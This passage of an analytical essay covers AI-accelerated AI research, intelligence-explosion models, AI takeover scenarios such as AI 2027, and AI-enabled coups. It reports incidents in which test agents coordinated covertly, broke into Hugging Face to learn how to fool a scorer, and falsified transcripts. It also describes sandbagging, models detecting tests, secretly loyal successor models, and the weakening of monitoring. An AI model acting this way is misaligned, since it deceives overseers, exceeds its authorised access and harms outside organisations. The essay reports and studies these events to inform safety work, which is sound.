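Chan and colleagues take their estimates of r from Ho and Whitfill (2025), who used historical data from three subfields of AI research. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, and 0.38 to 2.71 for the third subfield, so values below 1 are plausible in two of the three.

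Averaging the central estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The growth rate of software quality, A, is then proportional to A^0.39, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the previous one. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast as today after about eight and a half doublings, or about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. If the exponent were −0.39 instead, each doubling would take 31% longer than the last, and nine doublings would take more than twelve years.

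A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that twice as many researchers working at the same time would make more than twice as much progress, whereas economists usually assume that they get in each other's way. But keeping r the same and setting λ to 1 only lengthens the wait for a tenfold pace from about seventeen months to about twenty-three. The much bigger uncertainty is whether r is above 1 and would stay there.

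### What could hold the loop back

**Diminishing returns.** The estimates of r already allow for ideas getting harder to find, but they may allow too little. They come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, and some software improvements, such as the transformer (the design behind current language models), work well only on a large scale. If computing power stopped growing, r would probably be lower than the historical figures. However, most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which biases them downward.

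**Computing power for experiments.** Researchers need computing power as well as people to test their ideas. Chan and colleagues report that an intelligence explosion through software alone looks impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but possible if small experiments can show what will work at a large scale. Researchers already extrapolate from small experiments with some success, but nobody knows how far they can extrapolate.

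Tasks that resist automation could limit how much AI speeds up work. If AI did 90% of a job instantly and people did the remaining 10% at their old speed, the job would go only ten times as fast. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that an explosion could still happen if the remaining tasks were automated quickly enough, but they have no data on which tasks those will be.

Tadepalli argues that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The usual model assumes the opposite, that enough mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one. He therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work that a given computer can do on those tasks. Both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks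 left to people limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, a company spreads the same computers over more tasks without getting any more labour out of them.

Capability and efficiency each have their own version of r, and both have to exceed 1 to keep the loop going. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). At 1.07, a doubling of research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the required factor of 2. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both numbers exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. He warns that the 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are noisy and historical. The model also leaves out one of the main obstacles, the need for computers to run experiments.

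His more robust result is that efficiency is more likely to be the bottleneck, as it had the lower returns in 80% of the draws. None of the draws in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. Existing estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, and AI companies could settle much of the disagreement by publishing better measurements.

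Training a leading model can take three months or more. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord shows why such delays matter. He calls the time from one improved system to the next the generation time. In an old example by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, computers take two years to double in speed, then one year, then six months, and so on, so their speed becomes infinite after four years. This requires the generation time to shrink towards zero. If every generation takes at least some fixed time, only finitely many can occur before any given date, and progress stays finite however much each one adds.

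The same thing happens in Chan and colleagues' calculation. If the doublings kept shortening at the same rate, software quality would become infinite after about nineteen months, about two months after progress became ten times as fast as today. The ninth doubling would take about two weeks. If every generation needed a three-month training run, a single generation would have to achieve roughly six doublings, a 64-fold improvement, to keep up. Companies can improve a model more quickly by adjusting it after its initial training or changing the software around it, but Ord thinks these methods would soon stop producing improvements if the underlying model stayed the same.

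Ord leaves open the possibility of an intelligence explosion. He finds it plausible that progress would accelerate while machines took over from people, settle at a fast but steady percentage rate once AI generations could get no shorter, and then level off. A steady rate ten times today's would be enough to cause trouble. He suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, which would provide a warning with little effort.

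### Signs that the loop has begun

AI companies already use AI to build AI, with people still involved. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Chan and colleagues cite a later Anthropic figure for the share of all its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI and Google also report using AI in nearly all of their technical work, but they don't give comparable percentages.

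Discoveries do not necessarily increase as fast as the amount of code written. Anthropic's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. One reason, which METR (2026) analysed in July, is that people write more code when it takes less effort. In the simplest version of METR's model, a researcher's productivity is multiplied by 8 raised to the power of the share of working time spent on coding. A researcher who spends half their time coding becomes 2.8 times as productive, compared with 1.7 times for one who spends a quarter.

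There is stronger evidence that AI can carry out experiments than that it can choose them. Anthropic regularly asks its models to make a small AI training program run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold one. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

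Anthropic has also tested its models' judgement by taking 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asking the models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred the model's suggestion to the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. These results show that the models are improving, but not that they choose better than people in general, because Anthropic picked moments when people had gone wrong. The company says that deciding which problems matter and which results to trust is still a human strength.

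Scientific American quoted two unimpressed outsiders. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, said the big companies were jumping on a "hype train", and Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician, saw no sign of a fundamental change. It is reasonable to be suspicious of a company's statements about its own product, but METR's independent study found that the pace at Anthropic had indeed about doubled. According to Lorica, METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A separate METR report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with the company that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but said they might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning about automated research.

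AI already speeds up AI research. But nobody has shown that this feedback loop could sustain itself without more computers and people, as it would have to for software to drive an intelligence explosion.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that even rapid progress in AI would change the world suddenly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which were enormously important but took decades to have their full effect. Companies have to turn better AI methods into useful products, and then people, organisations and laws have to adapt. Factory owners got little benefit from electric motors until they rebuilt their factories around them, which took decades. Adoption is even slower where mistakes can kill people.

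Narayanan and Kapoor restated the thesis in September 2025, in *A Guide to Understanding AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and that there are many opportunities to intervene between a new ability and its effects. They think this would remain true even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on what it can do are external. Safety regulations and a shortage of hospital beds, for example, would still limit an AI that had rewritten its own code.

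They are probably right about most of the economy. Chan and colleagues similarly say that even superhuman AI might not accelerate technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulations take time. A better battery design changes little until someone builds a factory to make it. This is a good reason to doubt that a century's worth of discoveries in ten years would lead to a century's worth of economic change in the same period.

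The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor expect is less reassuring about disasters, because some of them need very few adopters. A new weapon becomes dangerous once one government or group has it, even if hospitals and schools don't use AI for another thirty years. Some adopters also move quickly. Anthropic's staff went from writing nearly all of the company's code to writing less than a fifth of it in about sixteen months. AI companies understand the technology, own the computers and need nobody's permission to use it on their own work, so the history of the electric motor is a poor guide to how quickly they will automate research. And if ministries, courts and safety agencies adopt AI as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, they will be poorly equipped to deal with those who adopt it quickly.

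David Thorstad disputes the idea of an intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that accelerating growth rarely lasts, so people who predict it need very good evidence. Ideas get harder to find, and a single bottleneck can slow a whole process. He also points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear improvement in tasks such as playing chess and predicting the weather. If intelligence improves this slowly while its inputs multiply, a machine that improves itself may not become much more intelligent.

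The measurements of r are the natural reply to the point about ideas, because they account for diminishing returns and are still mostly above 1. But their intervals are so wide that they fall well short of the evidence Thorstad asks for.

His chess example is weaker. Ord points out that chess ratings use a logarithmic scale, on which gaining a fixed number of points multiplies a player's odds of winning by a fixed factor. An improvement that is linear in rating points is therefore exponential in the odds. Neither scale is obviously the right one, so the example doesn't show whether progress is slow or fast.

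Even if Thorstad is right about the intelligence explosion, the estimate of a century of progress in a decade could still hold. Moorhouse and MacAskill's cautious case does not assume an accelerating loop. It requires AI to match human researchers, and the supply of AI labour then to keep growing for ten years at well below its recent rate. Someone who rejects that case has to argue that AI will not match human researchers, that growth in computing and efficiency will nearly stop, or, most convincingly, that experiments will limit progress much more tightly than the tenfold allowance suggests.

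### What speed does to decisions

Fast progress would cure diseases sooner, but Moorhouse and MacAskill worry about the people who would have to make decisions while it happens. They do not claim that it would be worse than slow progress overall. To show how little time these people would have, they imagine the events of the last hundred years squeezed into ten. The first test of an atomic bomb would come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis, in which the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, would last 31 hours instead of thirteen days. President Kennedy would have twenty minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, would have less than an hour to talk his submarine's captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo.

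Most of Kennedy's advisers at first favoured an air strike, and he settled on a naval blockade only after days of argument. His brother Robert, who took part in the discussions, later wrote that a decision made within twenty-four hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

Faster research does not make people think or act faster. If they also sped up tenfold, the same events would happen, only sooner. To picture research speeding up without them, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest imagining that technology had advanced at its actual pace since 1925, but that everyone had been awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

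The comparison with Cuba is not exact. The crisis lasted thirteen days partly because ships take time to cross the Atlantic and diplomats take time to exchange letters, and faster research would not directly change either. It would increase the number of new weapons and dangers that governments have to understand each year, and shorten the time they have to learn from one before the next arrives. AI advisers could help with some of this, if officials have access to them and trust them. But elections, treaties and court cases would keep roughly their present schedules, so an American president would have to deal with forty years' worth of new technology in a four-year term.

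## AI systems taking control

An AI takeover could well begin inside an AI company, as AI does more of the research and people check less of it. Chan and colleagues warn that people who do less of the research could also lose the expertise to find and fix problems, and that a misaligned system could "poison" the development of its successors.

### The race ending of *AI 2027*

The best-known account of how AI systems might take control is a fictional scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, with two endings that diverge in autumn 2027. They wrote the "race" ending first, then added the "slowdown" ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. In the "slowdown" ending, people keep control of the AI, but very few of them hold the power. The scenario was informed by about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people.

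In the story, an American company called OpenBrain trains a series of AI agents mainly to do AI research, because it plans to stay ahead by speeding up that research. A document sets out the goals and rules that the agents should follow, but most of the training rewards them for succeeding at difficult tasks. A smaller part rewards honesty, but OpenBrain can check honesty only where it can find out the truth. Everywhere else, a claim that only looks honest earns the same reward as an honest one.

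By September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any person. Training has left it with a drive to succeed at tasks and to push AI research forward, and it treats the company's written rules as a nuisance, much as some businesses treat regulations. Its many copies do most of the company's research, faster than the staff can follow. OpenBrain tells Agent-4 to make its successor, Agent-5, obey the written rules, but Agent-4 plans to make Agent-5 serve Agent-4 instead.

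Researchers find that Agent-4 does better at some alignment research when they add random noise to its internal workings, which suggests that it had been doing poor work on purpose. Tools for reading its internal states often show it considering deception and takeover. None of this is conclusive, and a Chinese project is only a couple of months behind. A committee of company leaders and government officials votes narrowly to carry on. The staff retrain Agent-4 until the warning signs disappear, but the retraining may only have taught it to hide them.

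Agent-4 then builds Agent-5 as planned. Agent-5 gives superb advice, and officials come to depend on it. During 2028 the American government, afraid of falling behind China, lets Agent-5 direct the building of robots, factories and weapons. China's best AI is misaligned too. When war threatens, the two systems negotiate a peace treaty and design a joint successor. Both governments think the successor will enforce the treaty, but it serves only the AIs. By 2030 it no longer needs human workers, and it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

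The steps of the story differ a good deal in how much support they have:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| A company trains AI mainly to do AI research | Argued from commercial incentives; companies now do much of this |
| Training produces goals other than the written ones | Argued in a companion study of AI goals, though the story has to pick one of several possible results |
| Researchers find signs of misalignment but no proof | Assumed |
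| The company continues because of a rival | Argued from competition; the other ending has the opposite vote |
| Agent-4 makes Agent-5 loyal to itself | Assumed |
| Governments give the AI factories and weapons | Argued from rivalry with China; the lack of any effective check is assumed |
| The AI kills people once it can do without them | Argued only in general terms, from the usefulness of resources |

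The most questionable assumption is that Agent-5 is loyal to Agent-4. To make it loyal, Agent-4 has to solve within weeks the alignment problem that its developers failed to solve. It has some advantages, since it is better at research than they are and can study its own workings. But an AI that doubted it could control a successor would have a reason to delay building one, just as people do.

Kokotajlo and colleagues compare their task to predicting how a third world war would go if it broke out in 2027, so nobody should expect the details to come true. Their story does a good job of showing that AI systems could gain control almost entirely with people's permission. Until the final year, the systems get nearly all of their power from people who have understandable reasons for handing it over.

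### The general argument

The Singularity Institute now goes by the name of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) makes the case for expecting disaster without relying on any particular story. It has four premises:

1. AI progress will not stop at the human level.
2. A superintelligence is very likely to behave in a goal-directed way.
3. It is very likely to pursue the wrong goals.
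4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous.

MIRI concludes that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's understanding and methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. This is a much stronger claim than that extinction might happen, and it holds only if all four premises are very probable. If each were 80% likely, given the ones before it, the chance of all four being true would be only 41%.

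There is strong evidence that human ability is not an upper limit for AI. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. The width of the birth canal has limited the size of the human brain, but a company can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. In three days, the program AlphaGo Zero taught itself the board game Go from scratch and became better than every human player.

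MIRI also infers that AI is unlikely to stay near the level of the best human scientists for long, but the evidence for this is weaker. Go programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest in about a year. Chess programs, however, took decades to get from beginner to world champion, and language models have spent several years somewhere between novice and expert at writing and programming. The danger depends heavily on how long AI stays at roughly human level. If it stays there for a few years, people could use it for safety research, study how it misbehaves while it is too weak to be fatal, and get used to monitoring it, but they could do very little in a few weeks. Estimates of the returns to research are too uncertain for us to know which to expect.

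### Would it have goals, and would they be wrong?

MIRI calls a system goal-directed if it keeps working towards an outcome and finds another route when something blocks the first. The system need not have feelings or desires. Companies are deliberately building agents like this, because an agent that gave up at the first obstacle would be useless on a month-long project.

An agent can work towards completing its current task without having any aim that outlasts it. A chess program, for example, selects moves to win the game but has no goal beyond it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that more resources or continued operation could help a system complete its task, but argue that this depends on the system and its constraints. A capable AI will not necessarily seek power. A takeover would require AI systems with aims that extend over years, or many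 short-lived copies whose aims fit together. Longer projects will push agents towards such aims, although developers could still divide the work into short tasks at some loss of efficiency.

The argument that AI systems would have the wrong goals is based on how developers train them. Developers reward behaviour rather than writing a goal into a modern system, and the training process adjusts billions of numbers until the behaviour improves. Different goals can lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour later. For example, a model that earns a reward whenever its program passes a set of tests may learn to write good programs, or it may learn to pass the tests by any available means.

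Optimists reply that language models have turned out better than the theory would suggest. They have learned a great deal about human values from their training text, they refuse most requests to do serious harm, and they are usually helpful. If more capable models are roughly as well-disposed, they may have faults, as people do, without trying to take control, and they could help correct the faults of the next generation. This is a reasonable view, but its evidence comes from systems that could not have taken over if they had tried. A model could also understand human values without acting on them, and could use that understanding to deceive people.

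An AI system's goals must match the intended ones more closely if the system resists correction. Developers can find and fix small errors in a system that accepts correction, but a small error may become permanent if the system resists the fix or hides the error. The argument for catastrophe can therefore hold even if some imperfect goals aren't fatal, but it does require that training often produce systems that evade correction. Nobody has established how often this would happen with systems much more capable than today's.

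### Learning by trial and error

People usually make a technology safe by fixing problems after they appear. MIRI argues that many of the problems with superintelligence will not appear naturally in systems too weak to be dangerous, so people will have to solve them on the first attempt that matters. Part of this argument is hard to deny, because nobody can safely give an AI that is able to take over the world the chance to do so in order to find out whether it would.

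Experience with weaker systems may still be useful. Engineers design bridges to withstand storms that have never happened, because they know how steel behaves under load. If AI improved gradually, developers could compare each generation with the previous one, and a safety method that had worked for ten generations would deserve some trust in the eleventh. But no one understands AI systems nearly as well as engineers understand steel. Steel also behaves the same whether or not an inspector is looking at it, while an AI that could recognise an inspection might behave well only until the inspection ended.

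Gradual progress also helps only if developers stop when a method fails. In *AI 2027*, the developers get a warning in time but continue anyway, so learning of the failure sooner would not have helped.

### Would the conflict be lethal?

Like Bostrom, MIRI expects a superintelligence with the wrong goals to come into conflict with people, because they might shut it down or build a rival, and because they use land and energy that it could use for other things. MIRI expects it to win because it would be better than people at science, strategy and war.

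Sienicki and Sienicki ask for more than this before accepting that everyone would die. The AI's actions would have to cause serious harm, the harm would have to spread, and attempts to stop it would have to fail. Even then, some people might survive and rebuild, since people live all over the world in very different conditions. Each step needs its own argument, because evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Outstanding results on intellectual tasks also do not establish that a system could carry out the whole sequence.

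They also distinguish extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, with no realistic way to regain influence over the future. Disempowerment is more plausible than extinction, because a machine securely in charge might give up little by leaving people a small part of the world's resources. But permanent disempowerment is also an existential catastrophe, so MIRI could be right that nobody should build such a machine yet even if it is wrong about extinction.

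Another hope is that there would be many AI systems with different goals, which might keep one another in check, as rival companies do. Some might also side with people. An incident in the summer of 2026 makes this harder to rely on.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research investigate on its premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what was essentially a very large attempt to cheat in an exam.

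The exam measured how well models could exploit flaws in software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Each was supposed to work alone and use one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. This was impossible for perhaps 30–40% of the programs. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave messages for one another. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the main unauthorised message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

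Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the hidden data for any of their tasks. But they believed, incorrectly, that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for not using the specified flaw. They attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to get the answers.

One agent acted as a coordinator and, while active, gave out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. When agents had little time left, recruiters persuaded them to try experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that the others could learn from the results. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack soon joined in. The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the activity was out of bounds and unethical, but they generally went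 along because it would help their "peers". One agent considered the attack malicious and refused.

The agents also tampered with the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, these were all small, obvious trial attempts, but they could not rule out subtler falsifications. In the cases they saw, the agents reasoned about deceiving the automated scorer, never people, but a method that fools a scorer can also fool a human investigator who reads the same transcript.

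These events bear directly on the disputed premises. The agents pursued an outcome for days, got around one obstacle after another, and sought access and information without being told to. Most of the agents involved recognised that they were doing wrong, so knowing human values better would not have helped. Agents that OpenAI had tried to keep apart organised themselves against its rules instead of keeping one another in check. However, about 95% of them were copies of a single model, and systems from rival companies, with different training, might cooperate less readily.

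The attack was still far from an AI takeover. The agents were trying to pass a test. The attack faded once many of the runs had ended, including those of its main coordinators, and it had produced little that helped to fool the scorer. To take over, AI systems would need aims that outlast a test, and they would have to hide from people for a long time and keep control of computers that their developer wanted to switch off. Chan and colleagues think that more capable systems might be able to keep operating outside their developers' infrastructure, as networks that are difficult to contain. Those systems would still have to overcome governments and armies.

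The circumstances were also unusual. About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the impossible tasks encouraged cheating. One researcher pointed out that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some cases, so some may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. If so, part of the problem may be fairly easy to fix. But the remaining 5% or so were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, running without its usual filters against hacking.

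OpenAI and the investigators agreed to limit the inquiry to seven questions. These did not include the three that matter most for judging the risk of takeover: how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. There is some reason to suspect a wider pattern, because OpenAI has disclosed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May.

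Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read themselves, so they spent roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits on having AI agents analyse it. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying and made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

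OpenAI responded better than OpenBrain did. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning (training by reward) to improve safety after a series of misalignment incidents. This was an easier decision than OpenBrain's in the story, since a company can slow part of its training for a while without giving up the race.

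Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. A search through about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. Most of those transcripts gave the model no opportunity to do anything similar, so the low overall rate does not measure how often models do this when they have the opportunity.

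The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately turned on and the usual safeguards turned off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. That rate can't be applied to ordinary use, but the result suggests that the trouble at OpenAI was not specific to one company's training.

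### What testing can establish

Sienicki and Sienicki describe the problem of control as a gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI is what AI systems can do at time t, and C_control is the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor and stop them. The formula only helps organise the question, since neither quantity has an agreed measure, and testers currently have trouble assessing both. Whether the gap is widening does not determine whether there is enough control, since even a constant gap may already be dangerous.

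Measuring what AI can do has become harder. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had previously evaluated had failed, but it sometimes misread subtle instructions and made poor choices on a more open-ended research task. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but the tasks were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on its abilities.

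Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its own models from "very low" in February to "low" in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the new rating by arguing that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from misalignment that appears only in some situations. It acknowledges weaknesses in this argument, including that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

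Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this reasoning for METR. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and used only the internal version of the report.

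If a model is considered safe mainly because it is not capable enough to be dangerous, that reason gets weaker as models become more capable. METR's difficulty with Mythos 5 also means that testers may not know when that reason no longer holds.

Tests of a model's intentions have a different weakness, which is that a model may behave well only because it suspects a test. When AISI examined a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, a later model, it found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment test. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to cut their emissions when they detected a laboratory test, so years of good laboratory results were poor evidence of how the cars performed on the road. A model that suspects a test may behave just as well when it suspects nothing, but testers can't establish this from its good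 behaviour in the test alone.

Monitoring models while they do real work avoids some of this difficulty. Developers commonly have a second AI read the first one's actions and written reasoning. Wijk and colleagues used such reasoning to work out the motive for the Hugging Face attack. The agents took great trouble to falsify records of their actions but made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning. Later models' reasoning may be less revealing. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that "alignment is not solved", which makes it more important to be able to follow what agents are doing. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. In *AI 2027*, the AI's thoughts are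 no longer in a language that people can read by the time its goals become dangerous.

Cotra says there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI would try to seize control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or merely taught them to do well on the benchmarks. She thinks it is too early to talk about "verifying" companies' safety claims, which are mostly too vague to prove or disprove. She would prefer that companies and outside investigators publish far more of the underlying evidence, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions.

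Experiments on whether alignment training carries over to new situations have had mixed results. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This reduced the models' misbehaviour to about zero on a test that put them in fictional dilemmas themselves, which is encouraging because giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AIs behaving well, also helped. But in December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies models' internal workings, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

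Both findings can be true, since some kinds of training may carry over much better than others. They are evidence that developers have some influence over a model's goals, but they give little support to the view that the problem is nearly solved. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models directly on cases that resembled their test. The test scores improved, but the results of separate audits did not, so a company that had looked only at the test would have thought the training had worked.

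## A small group taking power

If developers solved these problems and AI systems reliably did what they were told, a few people could use the systems to take over a country, or the world. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a very small group, or even one person, could carry out such a coup, and that established democracies would also be vulnerable.

### Why coups have needed so many people

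In August 1991 the Soviet defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB tried to depose Mikhail Gorbachev. They formally commanded nearly all the country's armed forces. The coup collapsed within three days, partly because officers would not attack the crowd around the Russian parliament and some tank crews changed sides.

Every ruler depends on people who could refuse. Soldiers have to turn up, clerks have to process the arrests, and engineers have to keep the power running. Many coups succeed anyway, but the plotters must first win over many people or convince them that resistance is hopeless, and any of those people may reveal the plot. If AI systems did the work of the soldiers, clerks and engineers, the plotters would only need to control those systems. Chan and colleagues extend the point to companies and branches of government, which they argue can check one another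 only while none is vastly better than the rest at planning and acting.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier. The simplest is for a leader to replace people with AI systems that obey the leader alone. A president could argue, for example, that the commander-in-chief should be able to command the military's AI directly. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that if the army rushed to deploy systems trained heavily to follow orders but little to follow the law, they might carry out any order that was not flagrantly illegal. The president could then invent an emergency to make the order look legal.

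The leaders of an AI company could also make its AI systems secretly loyal to them. The study's example is a military robot that passes its security tests and later takes part in a coup, so an army might unknowingly buy the plotters' weapons. The plotters would not have to tamper with every system themselves, because a secretly loyal AI that does research could make its successors loyal in the same way. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that if a company's written rules tell its AI to obey the chief executive, the chief executive could order it to make the next generation secretly obedient, probably without breaking any law.

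The third danger is exclusive access to powerful systems. A company might reserve a model for its top managers that is much better at political strategy than any it sells. They could use it to choose allies, win over regulators and plan campaigns, while their opponents had only the public version. Each step might look like ordinary lobbying, so it would be hard to say when the managers had seized power illegitimately.

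Nobody has yet carried out a coup like this, so the study's argument is based on what very capable AI would make possible. Its most doubtful assumption is that the plotters could make the AI loyal. They would have the same trouble with alignment training as honest developers, and less help from colleagues. If they got it wrong, an AI that obeyed nobody might end up in control of the country. Because an AI-enabled coup requires alignment to work at least well enough for the plotters, better alignment methods would not prevent one and might make it easier.

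### The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*

In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain abandons Agent-4 and returns to models whose reasoning people can read. The American government merges the company's domestic rivals into it, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. Researchers then build a series of aligned models, and by April 2028 they have a superintelligence called Safer-4.

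The models' rules are vague, but they seem to put the company's leaders at the top of the chain of command. Some of the people in charge fantasise about taking over the world, but none of them tries. Some have scruples, others fear that their allies or the AI would betray them, and the models' readable reasoning makes secret loyalties easier to detect. They set up an Oversight Committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. The whole committee must approve any change to the rules. All the members, their staff and their AI assistants can read every exchange with the models, so no member can secretly ask them for help plotting against the others.

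The committee allows a mostly fair presidential election in 2028. It gives both major parties the same access to AI advice, partly on principle and partly because a member might otherwise go to the press. The Vice President is running, and voters at public meetings ask him who controls the AI. He describes the committee as a group of experts. His opponent wants Congress to take control, and he replies that Congress would be too slow. Most of the public accepts this, and he wins.

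Kokotajlo and colleagues don't say who rules in the end. The committee might give up its power if its members disagreed, because some of them could alert Congress and the AI systems would not all be on one side. But the members might instead try to keep power, out of ambition or fear of what investigators would find if they lost it. Their AI could offer them a plan that was very unlikely to fail and perhaps involved no violence. In the story, it has already helped organise a bloodless coup in China. The struggle would probably be over by the end of 2028, before the public knew about it.

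Even in this more hopeful ending, democracy survives the election only because the committee is divided and its members can watch one another, and a slightly different committee might have behaved much worse.

*AI 2040*, a scenario by Larsen, Dean and colleagues, argues that even if companies manage to align their AI, a tiny group or a single person would control the world's only superintelligences "for some months". Some of the options the AI presented to them would amount to taking over the world. Larsen and colleagues guess that the heads of the leading companies understand this and continue anyway, perhaps because each considers himself a lesser evil than his rivals.

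### Does it take a long lead?

*AI 2040* also predicts that the winner of the race will have only a small lead. The two claims are compatible if AI research has become very fast by then. *AI 2027* assumed that OpenBrain's rivals were three to nine months behind. A three-month lead is modest at today's pace, but if research ran ten times as fast, it would equal two and a half years of today's progress. The leader would still have only three months to use that advantage if the next company's research sped up just as much.

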